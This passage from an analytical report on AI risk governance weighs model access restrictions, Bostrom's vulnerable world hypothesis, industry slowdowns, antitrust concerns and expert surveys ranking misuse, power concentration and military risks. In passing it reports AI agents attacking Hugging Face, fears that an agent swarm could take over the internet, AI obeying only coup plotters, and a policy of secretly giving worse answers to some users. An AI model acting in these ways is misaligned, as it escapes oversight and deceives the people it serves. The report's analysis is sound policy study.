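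Bales argues only that a polycrisis is plausible enough to deserve study. He deliberately focuses on what could go wrong, setting aside the ways AI could help defenders and the interactions that would reduce harm, such as an early accident leading to careful regulation. He also assumes a world where no single actor dominates, people can keep up with the pace of change, and no AI has unlimited ambitions. His argument is a good reason not to estimate each risk separately and add up the results. It is much weaker evidence that the interactions would do more harm than good overall, since he leaves out most of the helpful ones.

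### Restricting or releasing powerful models

The remedies conflict most clearly over who should have access to powerful models. Restricting access makes misuse harder, but it leaves the model's abilities with the developer and whomever the developer chooses. Publishing the weights would spread those abilities widely, including to people who want to do harm.

Restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview gave defenders a head start through Project Glasswing, Anthropic's consortium for scanning critical infrastructure for software flaws, but it could also give member companies a commercial advantage. A security company inside the consortium could, for example, offer customers a better service than an equally skilled competitor outside it. AI Central's *The "Safety" Cartel* points out that members had exclusive access to a model that Anthropic described as far more capable than any available to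 the public. It cites an April analysis in ProMarket arguing that this could violate the Sherman Act, the main US law against agreements that restrain trade.

OpenAI restricted GPT-6 Astra more narrowly. It began offering the model to customers in September but limited the full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). A school or shop can therefore use a leading model, while people who test computer systems by attacking them need permission to use those capabilities. This concentrates less power than withholding the whole model, but it protects the public only as long as the ordinary version keeps refusing dangerous requests and nobody steals the weights.

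The best argument for restriction is that a developer can release a withheld model later but can never recall the copies of a published one. Waiting is therefore valuable when nobody yet knows how dangerous a model is.

In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, the computer scientist Andy Konwinski makes a strong case for wider access while accepting that misuse is a serious danger. He argues that safety depends on correcting errors, and that medicine and aviation became safer because people could openly challenge assumptions and find mistakes. He also fears that a company that controls access will come to see itself as the technology's governor. His example is a policy under which Anthropic could secretly give worse answers to users who appeared to be training competing AI systems. Anthropic reversed the policy after criticism, but Konwinski objects that the company had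 assumed the decision was its to make.

The error-correction argument works well for faults that developers can fix once someone finds them, but less well for biological weapons, because discovering that a model can help people make a virus does not protect anyone from the virus. Konwinski accepts limits on openness. He proposes a research commons, in which scientists from many institutions would share advanced models and enough computing power to work at the frontier. This would let more people study powerful models without giving everyone the weights. Somebody would still have to decide who could join, and Konwinski concedes that the commons could not match the largest companies' budgets.

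Restriction and release conflict less when the restriction is temporary. Open-weight models trail closed ones by roughly four to seven months on cyber tasks, so restricting a closed model gives only brief protection. Those with access also have only a brief exclusive advantage, unless AI greatly speeds up research. For cyber capabilities, a developer could restrict access while defenders repair the flaws a model finds, then widen access. Longer restrictions make more sense for the most dangerous biological advice, because defences against disease take longer to build and few customers need such advice for legitimate work.

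### Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis

A developer's restrictions stop working once somebody else can build and release the same technology. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, considers the extreme version of this problem. It compares inventing things to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Humanity has drawn many white balls, which are beneficial technologies, and some grey ones, whose effects are mixed. It has not yet drawn a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

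Bostrom hypothesises that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing things that nearly everyone condemns. The world also cannot reliably solve global coordination problems, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would destroy civilisation if they could.

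He distinguishes four types of vulnerability:

- **Type 1:** Mass destruction becomes so easy that a few malicious people can cause it, as if anyone could make a nuclear bomb from common materials.
- **Type 2a:** Powerful actors can devastate civilisation and have an incentive to do so, as when a state could safely destroy its rival by striking first.
- **Type 2b:** Many actors each gain from doing a little damage, which adds up to devastation, as in a much worse version of global warming.
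- **Type 0:** A technology has a hidden danger, so people cause devastation by accident.

Type 1 is malicious misuse in its most extreme form, and type 2a resembles a failure of nuclear deterrence. Concentrated power is not one of the four types, but trying to prevent them may lead to it.

Bostrom thinks neither restricting technology nor changing people's motives is a promising general solution. That leaves much stronger preventive policing, mainly for type 1, and effective global governance, mainly for types 2a and 2b. The policing would have to be almost perfect against a weapon that is easy to make. If 1,000 people tried to use such a weapon in a year and the police had a 99.9% chance of stopping each of them, there would still be about a 63% chance that at least one succeeded.

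Bostrom imagines a "high-tech panopticon" to show what nearly perfect policing might require. Everyone wears a device that constantly records sound and video, software looks for suspicious activity, and officers examine whatever it flags. The system could hide people's faces and names until an investigator needed them. Global governance would also be necessary, because a state that refused to police its population could endanger everyone, and because states would have to be kept from attacking one another. Bostrom treats the vulnerable world hypothesis as one reason to strengthen these powers, but says other reasons might outweigh it.

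A surveillance system that can find every would-be mass murderer can also find every dissident, and nobody could remove a tyrannical world government strong enough to enforce its rules everywhere. Bostrom acknowledges this risk. Suppose the chance of a devastating attack is 0.1% a year without such a system, or about 10% over a century. If the system removes that risk but has a 0.2% chance each year of falling under the control of a permanent tyrant, the chance of tyranny over a century is about 18%. These numbers are invented, and different ones would favour surveillance.

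The hypothesis also does not establish that AI is a black ball or will help someone draw one. Total surveillance would be hard to justify while narrower measures, such as checks on orders for genetic material, could still provide much of the protection. Bostrom's argument would become much stronger if a weapon appeared that people could make at home with ordinary materials, because there would be no supplier to monitor.

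### Agreed slowdowns

Slower AI development could give defenders more time without mass surveillance. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI paused some training and slowed other work, according to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (12 September 2026), Amodei called for the whole industry to slow down. He thought AI was greatly speeding up its own development, and worried that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet.

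Amodei wants companies to take enough time to make models safe and to let outsiders confirm it, without stopping training. He thinks an extra year or two before models become critically capable could greatly reduce the danger. In his view, a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because models then were too weak for researchers to learn much about these risks from them.

His plan has three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, much as some banks have supervisors working inside them. Anthropic committed to this immediately. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of development, with government support. Third, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step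 Plan* reports that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, promised to admit evaluators too, and that Elon Musk endorsed the call.

Such an agreement could reduce racing because a careful company would no longer lose ground to its rivals. Suppose one company leads another by four months. If it alone spends three months on extra safety tests, its lead shrinks to one month, but if both companies do so, the lead stays at four. Each company has to know that the other is really waiting, so the evaluators are useful for confirming this even if they find nothing wrong. But a third company that has not joined gains three months on both.

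That third company might be Chinese. According to Homeland Security News Wire, Amodei's plan includes strict limits on AI chip exports, which would make it harder for China to catch up during a slowdown. But Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, quotes the Chinese newspaper *Global Times*, which called the plan an attempt to hold China back and exclude it from global governance. A slowdown that preserves an American lead may therefore ease the race between American companies but leave China as fearful as before, or more so.

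The effect of a slowdown also depends on what the companies slow down. According to Outlook India, Musk thought research itself was unlikely to slow, but companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. This would make misuse harder, but it would widen the gap between what a company's staff can use and what everyone else can. Such exclusive access is a risk factor for a coup. Limits on the training or internal use of new models would avoid that problem, although they would be harder to check than limits on release.

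### The worry about protecting incumbents

Competition law discourages rivals from agreeing to produce less. US courts could treat a slowdown as an agreement between competitors to restrict output or slow innovation, according to Holland & Knight. Amodei asked for a "narrow waiver" for certain conversations about safety, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, but Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes AI companies asking Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown.

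Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, said people should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that want both new regulation and an antitrust exemption, because the combination could protect them from challengers. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the smaller AI company Cohere, also objected to a few companies writing the rules. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an exemption a ruse. Even OpenAI's chief lobbyist saw no need for a waiver just to discuss safety with Anthropic and Google.

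He may well be right about discussions, but an agreement to wait is different. In 2014 the US competition agencies said that companies could generally share technical information about cyber threats, but Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* notes that this does not necessarily cover agreements about the pace of development or release dates. A company can therefore probably warn its competitors about a dangerous fault, but would take a legal risk by agreeing with them to postpone a model. The question was still open on 17 November, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked contributors whether agreements to slow new capabilities needed special protection.

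The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that burdensome rules would crush new companies that cannot afford to comply. That is a good objection to rules that apply to every developer. A rule that slowed only the most capable models would cost a newcomer little until it neared the frontier, and the newcomer could catch up while the leaders were held back. But the rule would then slow the newcomer just as it was about to overtake them, so it could shrink the leaders' advantage while making them harder to replace.

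In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial racing is harmful. But he questions whether the industry should regulate itself, especially since he thinks Anthropic is winning the race. A legislature could reduce this conflict of interest by setting limits that expire unless it renews them. Companies would still lobby the legislature, but their opponents could take part in the debate.

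### The White House Accord

On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which does not include a slowdown. According to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), each company promises to monitor its models for dangerous capabilities and behaviour, have an internal team check those controls, work with an independent outside auditor, and appoint a board committee to oversee the process.

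HotHardware's *Trump Order Renames AI To Super Intelligence* reports that supporters see the Accord as a flexible way to keep safeguards up to date without slowing innovation. The outside audits could be useful, since a company may overlook or hide its own failures. But Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, objects that the companies can still define the scope and scale of their own oversight. The Accord also has no deadlines or penalties, and it does little to ease racing because no company promises to wait for another.

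The text says it may make sense to turn these steps into law later. AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage* argues that the six companies would then have written rules they already satisfy, while smaller and open-weight developers would have to pay for new auditors and internal teams. This is speculation, since no such law exists, but an earlier OpenAI plan for governing frontier AI gives some reason for concern. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) found that the plan specified preemption, in which federal law overrides state law, far more fully than the methods for measuring danger.

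### Comparing remedies across the channels

The table gives a judgement on how each of six remedies would affect each channel, with the main reason. Several of these judgements could change depending on the details of the remedy.

| Remedy | Economic concentration | Political and military destabilisation | Malicious misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict powerful models to approved users | Harm: developers choose who gets the best tools | Uncertain: outsiders lose dangerous tools, but insiders gain exclusive access | Help: defenders get a head start |
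| Publish model weights | Help: competitors can build on the model without permission | Uncertain: courts and critics gain tools, but so do rulers and armies | Harm: developers cannot refuse requests or recall copies |
| Mass surveillance | Uncertain: the effect depends on who supplies and controls the system | Harm: rulers can find and punish critics | Help: police may find plots that leave traces |
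| Agreed slowdown with outside checks | Uncertain: followers can catch up but may struggle to overtake | Uncertain: it helps if rival states join, but may alarm those left out | Help: defenders have more time |
| Independent inspection of developers and government AI | Help: authorities notice sooner if one company pulls far ahead | Help: plotters find it harder to hide AI that obeys only them | Help: inspectors can find weak safeguards |
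| Faster software repair and outbreak control | Uncertain: a few companies may sell most of the defences | Help: a surprise cyberattack achieves less | Help: fewer attacks succeed or spread |

Independent inspection could help with all three channels, provided the inspectors answer to neither the companies nor the head of government. They would need access to the models a developer uses internally as well as those it sells, and courts or a parliamentary committee would need to see their findings. Small developers could be exempt until their models reached a dangerous level of capability, because the cost of inspection might otherwise strengthen large companies against them.

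Some legal limits on governments also avoid the conflict between preventing misuse and preventing tyranny. The Decoder reports that Amodei has proposed banning the domestic use of autonomous weapons and closing a loophole that lets agencies obtain personal data from commercial brokers. Neither limit would give a terrorist better access to a dangerous model, though the police might lose some useful evidence.

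Bales suggests giving priority to preventing concentrated power and protecting society's ability to think and cooperate. Better defences serve the second aim because a government facing fewer emergencies has more time for other problems. They also make the other trade-offs easier. If hospitals repaired their software within hours and health services contained outbreaks early, developers could safely give more people access to powerful models, and governments would have a weaker excuse for reading everyone's messages.

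## Comparing the channels by likelihood, severity and reversibility

Some defences help against all three channels, but a government with a limited budget still has to decide how much to spend on each. The most systematic attempt to inform that choice is *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, June 2026). It reports a Delphi study, in which 272 experts from 37 countries answered the same questions anonymously in three rounds between September and November 2025, and saw one another's figures and reasons between rounds.

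### What the 272 experts estimated

The 24 risks in the study are the subdomains of the MIT repository. Each expert rated only the risks they claimed to know about. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the five years to 2030. Catastrophic harm meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or intangible damage on a similar scale, such as a global collapse of democracy.

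The experts did this for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", organisations and governments add no new measures against AI risks. Under "pragmatic mitigation", they make practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. The table shows the average chance of catastrophe for the three risks closest to the channels.

| Risk in the study | Nearest channel | Business as usual (95% interval) | Pragmatic mitigation | Experts claiming the field |
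|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons and cyberattacks | Malicious misuse | 21.0% (15.1 to 27.5%) | 12% | 84 |
| Power centralisation | Economic concentration and political destabilisation | 18.0% (12.1 to 24.8%) | 11% | 80 |
| Competitive dynamics | Military destabilisation, as a proxy only | 16.6% (12.0 to 21.6%) | 7% | 68 |

These figures do not establish an order, because each interval contains the other two estimates. Weapons and cyberattacks are three points ahead of power centralisation, but if the two groups of experts were independent samples, the 95% interval for that gap would run from about −6 to +12 points. Average severity differs even less, at 3.47 on the five-point scale for power centralisation and 3.49 for each of the other two.

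The intervals also measure only how much the averages might change with a different sample of similar experts. They would be just as narrow if all the experts were wrong in the same direction.

The risk categories also match the channels only loosely. Power centralisation covers both wealth and political power, so an expert who feared a monopoly and one who feared a dictator answered under the same heading. Inequality and unemployment formed a separate risk, with an 11% chance of catastrophe even after mitigation.

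Competitive dynamics is a poor proxy for military destabilisation, so the 16.6% is not an estimate of the risk of war. Saeri and colleagues described competitive dynamics to the experts as a race between developers or states that makes them more likely to release unsafe, error-prone systems, which is the danger Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman modelled. An expert who worried that AI would expose a rival's submarines or provoke a preventive attack had no obvious place to record it, and autonomous weapons came under a separate category, "weapons and cyberattacks".

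### Why 21% is not a one-in-five chance of mass death

The definition of catastrophe puts both a million deaths and a loss of $100 billion at the top level, which amounts to valuing a death at $100,000. One expert wrote that cyberattacks involving AI already cost far more than $20 billion a year, a threshold that seems to come from spreading the $100 billion over five years. For that expert, the catastrophe had already begun, in the form of stolen money and disrupted businesses. Part of the 21% may therefore reflect expensive cybercrime rather than epidemics.

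The threshold may instead understate political harms. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that "authoritarian lock-in", which shares the top level with a million deaths, might be closer in severity to more than 100 million deaths. If so, a typical catastrophe in the second row of the table would be far worse than one in the first row that barely meets the threshold.

People who specialise in a danger may be unusually worried about it. A separate question gives a partial check, because all the experts, including non-specialists, saw all 24 risks and chose up to three that concerned them most. Weapons and cyberattacks again came first, chosen by 26.8% of experts, and power centralisation again came second, with 23.5%. Competitive dynamics, third in the table, was not among the five most popular choices, despite sharing the highest severity score.

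Domain experts also tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting events. Saeri and colleagues cite forecasting tournaments in which the estimates for 2030 were between 0.01% and 0.35%. Those tournaments used a much stricter definition, such as 800 million deaths, so the difference does not measure how far the panel overestimated. There is still some reason to suspect the panel's estimates, because even with mitigation the average chance of catastrophe was at least 5% for all 24 risks, including exposure to toxic content and the devaluation of human creativity. A few alarmed experts can raise an average that far, since it reaches 5% if one in ten says 50% and the rest say zero.

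The panel finished before better evidence appeared in 2026. If the experts answered again, they might raise the figure for cyberattacks because of the results on AISI's hardened cyber range, and they might lower the figure for biological weapons because of the biology trial's null result. Since the study combines the two, it would be hard to tell what had changed.

Nobody can add up the rows either. Saeri and colleagues did not ask for the chance that at least one catastrophe happens. If the three risks were independent, it would be

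1 − (0.79 × 0.82 × 0.834) ≈ 46%.

The chance of at least one of these catastrophes would be 21% if the less likely ones only happened together with the most likely one, and about 56% if no two could happen together. The actual figure depends on how the risks are related, which the study did not measure.

### Surveys that asked something else

Other surveys put the risks in a different order, largely because they asked different people different questions. For *Governing rapid technological change* (2025), Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues consulted 29 European policymakers, researchers and others in mid-2024. They used a "policy Delphi", which explores disagreement instead of seeking consensus. When they asked about risks to democratic societies, concentration of power came first with 55%, followed by disinformation with 46%, algorithmic discrimination with 41% and economic disruption with 32%.

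The question was about democracy, which made answers about power more likely, so the result is weak support for ranking power above weapons. Only 22 people took part in that round, and the lead over disinformation was about two people. The result is better evidence of what concerned European policy specialists than of which danger is greatest.

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 researchers from leading AI companies and universities in August and September 2025. Twenty of them counted the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks. The worries they raised most often were concentrated power and progress that speeds up in secret. Again the subject of the interviews shaped the answers, since a company that secretly automates its research could obviously gain exclusive power.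 But these researchers know how such a company works, so their concern is more informative than a general fear of big business.

The largest surveys come from AI Impacts, a research project that questions people who have published at leading AI venues. Its *FAQ* lists rounds in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that the 2023 round had 2,778 respondents. More than half thought that AI's effects on misinformation, authoritarian control and inequality each deserved "substantial" or "extreme" concern. Between 38% and 51%, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. These answers show widespread worry, but they don't rank the channels by probability, because a researcher can be extremely concerned about something unlikely. People who are expert in building AI may also have poor judgement about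 coups or epidemics.

Wording can greatly change survey answers. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns about framing effects and about which researchers choose to respond. In the 2023 survey, the combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047. When the question was whether machines could fully take over every occupation, the 50% date was 2116. The two questions are not identical, but the difference between a task and a job can't easily explain a 69-year gap. Compared with a gap that large, a lead of three percentage points between two risks looks very small.

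80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, ranks world problems by how large they are, how neglected they are and how easily people can make progress on them. The ranking is meant to help people decide where to work, so a serious danger that thousands of capable people already work on can rank below a smaller one that almost nobody has studied. Even if the Delphi panel is right that weapons and cyberattacks are the most likely catastrophe, a young lawyer could still do more good by working on limits to executive power.

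### How the criterion changes the order

The Delphi figures measure the chance of crossing a threshold by 2030, but not how long the harm lasts. A simple way to include duration is to multiply the chance of a catastrophe by the harm it does each year and the number of years the harm lasts. In the following example, the two probabilities come from the Delphi study, and all the other numbers are invented.

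| Catastrophe | Chance | Harm a year | Duration | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | 21% | 1 unit | 2 years | 0.42 |
| Entrenched rule | 18% | 0.2 units | 50 years | 1.8 |

The attack is more likely and does five times as much harm in a year, but entrenched rule has more than four times the expected harm because it lasts so long. A politician thinking about the next two years would therefore put the attack first, even though entrenched rule is the greater risk over the next two generations.

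The result depends heavily on the assumption that entrenched rule lasts 50 years. If people have the same chance h of ending it each year, it lasts 1/h years on average, so 50 years implies an annual chance of 2%. If the chance is 10%, the rule lasts ten years on average and its expected harm falls to 0.36, below that of the attack. The ranking reverses at an annual chance of about 8.6%. No regime of this kind has ever existed, so nobody can estimate the chance to within a few percentage points.

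The calculation also doesn't account for the permanence of death. A country may recover from an epidemic in two years, but a victim who would have lived another 40 years loses all of them. Counting every lost year of life, as health economists often do, could make the attack rank first again. People who care most about existential risk have a different objection. They would ignore any attack from which humanity recovers, however terrible, and compare only the small chances that each channel ends in a permanent loss for humanity. The Delphi study doesn't allow that comparison, because its top severity level covers everything from $100 billion in losses to human extinction.

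### Reversibility, evidence, neglect and tractability

Economic concentration is probably the easiest to reverse, at least while people's work still gives them influence. Entrenched political power is irreversible by definition, so the uncertainty is about whether AI can produce it.

Governments can reverse military destabilisation until a war starts, but a nuclear exchange would be irreversible. The reversibility of misuse varies more from case to case. A hospital can restore its computers after an attack, whereas a new disease might keep spreading after police arrest whoever released it.

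The channels also differ in how well anyone can measure them. Evidence is best for cyberattacks, which researchers can test in simulated networks. Market shares and payroll records provide evidence about economic concentration, but only in today's economy. Evidence about nuclear crises comes from simulations and theory, and evidence about coups comes mostly from argument. A planner who funded only what the data support would spend heavily on cyber defence and very little on protection against a coup. That would be a mistake if the evidence differs mainly because some risks are easier to study in a laboratory than others.

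Company reports offer a rough measure of neglect. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Unmitigated?*, looked for any public statement by a large listed company that one of the same 24 risks exists or matters. They examined annual reports and other documents from 200 companies in early 2026, using a language model to classify passages and people to check the results. These are the findings for the 100 largest companies:

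| Risk | Companies acknowledging it |
|---|---|
| Discrimination | 41% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 35% |
| Inequality and unemployment | 3% |
| Power centralisation | 0% |
| Competitive dynamics | 0% |

Across all the risks except AI welfare, Saeri and colleagues found no clear relationship between how severe the Delphi experts thought a risk was and how many companies acknowledged it (rank correlation −0.16, interval −0.54 to 0.28). None of the 13 general-purpose AI developers among the 100 largest companies mentioned the concentration of power, even though the experts gave such developers much of the responsibility for dealing with it.

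The zeros arise because companies use annual reports to warn investors about possible financial losses. A cyberattack or a discrimination lawsuit would cause such losses, but a larger market share benefits shareholders. A company that described its own growing power as a danger would also give competition authorities a statement to use against it. The zeros are therefore strong evidence that voluntary reporting will not reveal this risk.

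They are weaker evidence that nobody is working on it. Competition authorities, courts and academics have all taken up parts of the problem, and a company can manage a risk without writing about it. Saeri and colleagues sampled only listed companies, which leaves out OpenAI and Anthropic. Anthropic's chief executive has written at length about the concentration of power. Military destabilisation, including threats to nuclear deterrence, is also outside what a company such as a supermarket chain would be expected to report on. A better measure of neglect would count the money and staff that governments, universities and charities devote to each channel.

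In the two Delphi scenarios, mitigation cuts the chance of catastrophe by about 43% for weapons and cyberattacks, 39% for power centralisation and 58% for competitive dynamics, which gives a hint about how tractable each risk is. One expert called power centralisation "perhaps the most stubbornly persistent risk", because the organisations that build AI are often best placed to collect its benefits. That fits its smaller reduction, although the difference between 39% and 43% is too small to mean much.

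The large reduction for competitive dynamics is more surprising, given how hard it has been to get rivals to agree on anything. It may be due to the scenario, in which experts had to assume that organisations and governments make reasonable efforts at mitigation. A race is much less dangerous if every competitor makes such efforts, but getting them all to do so is difficult. The experts may also have imagined quite different policies, because Saeri and colleagues deliberately kept the description of mitigation short. They did not ask which measures work or what they cost, and they note that a risk with a higher initial estimate has further to fall.

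Misuse seems the most tractable channel in the short term because software repair and checks by laboratory suppliers can start immediately, without a rival's consent. Limits on a government's own use of AI are technically simple, but they need the approval of a legislature whose leaders may not want them. Military restraint usually needs an adversary's agreement as well.

### The case against ranking

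All these comparisons treat the risk from each channel as separate, but the channels affect one another. Suppose criminals disable part of a country's communications network during a nuclear crisis, the army mistakes this for the start of an attack, and a war follows. One expert might count the deaths under cyberattacks and another under competitive dynamics. If both risks include the same war, comparing them does little to help a government decide which to prevent, since stopping either the criminals or the army's hasty reaction would have avoided the war.

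Ranking the dangers is also a poor guide to spending. In another invented example, a government has $2 billion. The first billion spent against misuse prevents 3 units of harm and the second prevents 1, because the government funds the most cost-effective measures first. The first billion spent against concentrated power prevents 2. Spending both billions on misuse, the top-ranked danger, prevents 4 units, while spending one on each danger prevents 5. The government can divide the money sensibly without deciding which danger is larger if it knows how much harm the next billion would prevent in each field.

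The most fundamental objection comes from *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025), which argues that analysts cannot list everything that could go wrong with frontier AI, and that probabilities lose much of their meaning when the list of outcomes is incomplete. A drug regulator may not know how often a new medicine will damage the liver, but knows what liver damage is and how to recognise it. An analyst estimating the chance of an AI catastrophe may not have thought of the one that happens. People also tend to judge the future by the worst thing they have already seen, which would lead them to give more weight to cyberattacks than to a coup by machines, because only cyberattacks have happened.

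Carpenter and colleagues do not want to abandon numbers. They propose that one group should write detailed scenarios and a separate group, of insurance underwriters, should estimate how likely each one is and what it would cost. American insurers already do something similar for terrorism. In 2024 the US government asked them to estimate their losses from an imaginary radioactive bomb at a particular street corner in Atlanta, down to the wind direction. In the simplest version of the model, the total loss over a period t is

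X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(t),

where N(t) is the number of catastrophes in that time and each Z is the loss from one of them. Detailed scenarios help to estimate Z, and Carpenter and colleagues think they can also reduce excessive fear, because an implausible story looks less likely once someone has to fill in every step.

The method suits misuse well, since an attack happens at a particular time and place and causes financial losses that can be estimated. It suits gradual concentration much less well, because people lose their influence over a government slowly, and underwriters have no way to price that loss. Governments that relied on this method alone would probably learn most about misuse, which they already understand best.

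Forecasters could build a track record by predicting smaller events that will soon have a clear answer. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes a survey from May and June 2026 in which the Forecasting Research Institute asked about losses from cybercrime and the chance that one of the ten largest economies would slide into authoritarianism. The institute also asked how the answers would change if AI progressed at different speeds, which helps separate risks from AI from those that would exist anyway. A forecaster who predicts cybercrime losses accurately for five years deserves more trust on cybercrime, but only slightly more on an unprecedented catastrophe.

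How people rank the channels depends partly on their values, so better forecasts would not settle the argument. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used language models to extract the reasoning of guests on a popular technology podcast. On existential risk and jobs, the guests differed mainly in their forecasts and causal beliefs, which evidence could in principle correct. But Sam Altman and the investor Ray Dalio, who agree that AI will eliminate jobs, differed on values as well as facts. They disagreed about whether the gains will go to a few people and whether a change that benefits people on average justifies the loss of stability. Comparing the channels requires even more value judgements, such as how many lives a country's freedom is worth.

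Despite these objections, a finance ministry still has to choose which risks to spend on. If it spends ten times as much on cyber defence as on independent inspection of government AI, it has ranked the two, whether or not it publishes a list. If it explains its choice by saying that attacks are happening now and software is quick to repair, critics can respond to those reasons. They can reply that hospitals can restore their computers, but citizens may have only a few years to set limits on an automated police force.
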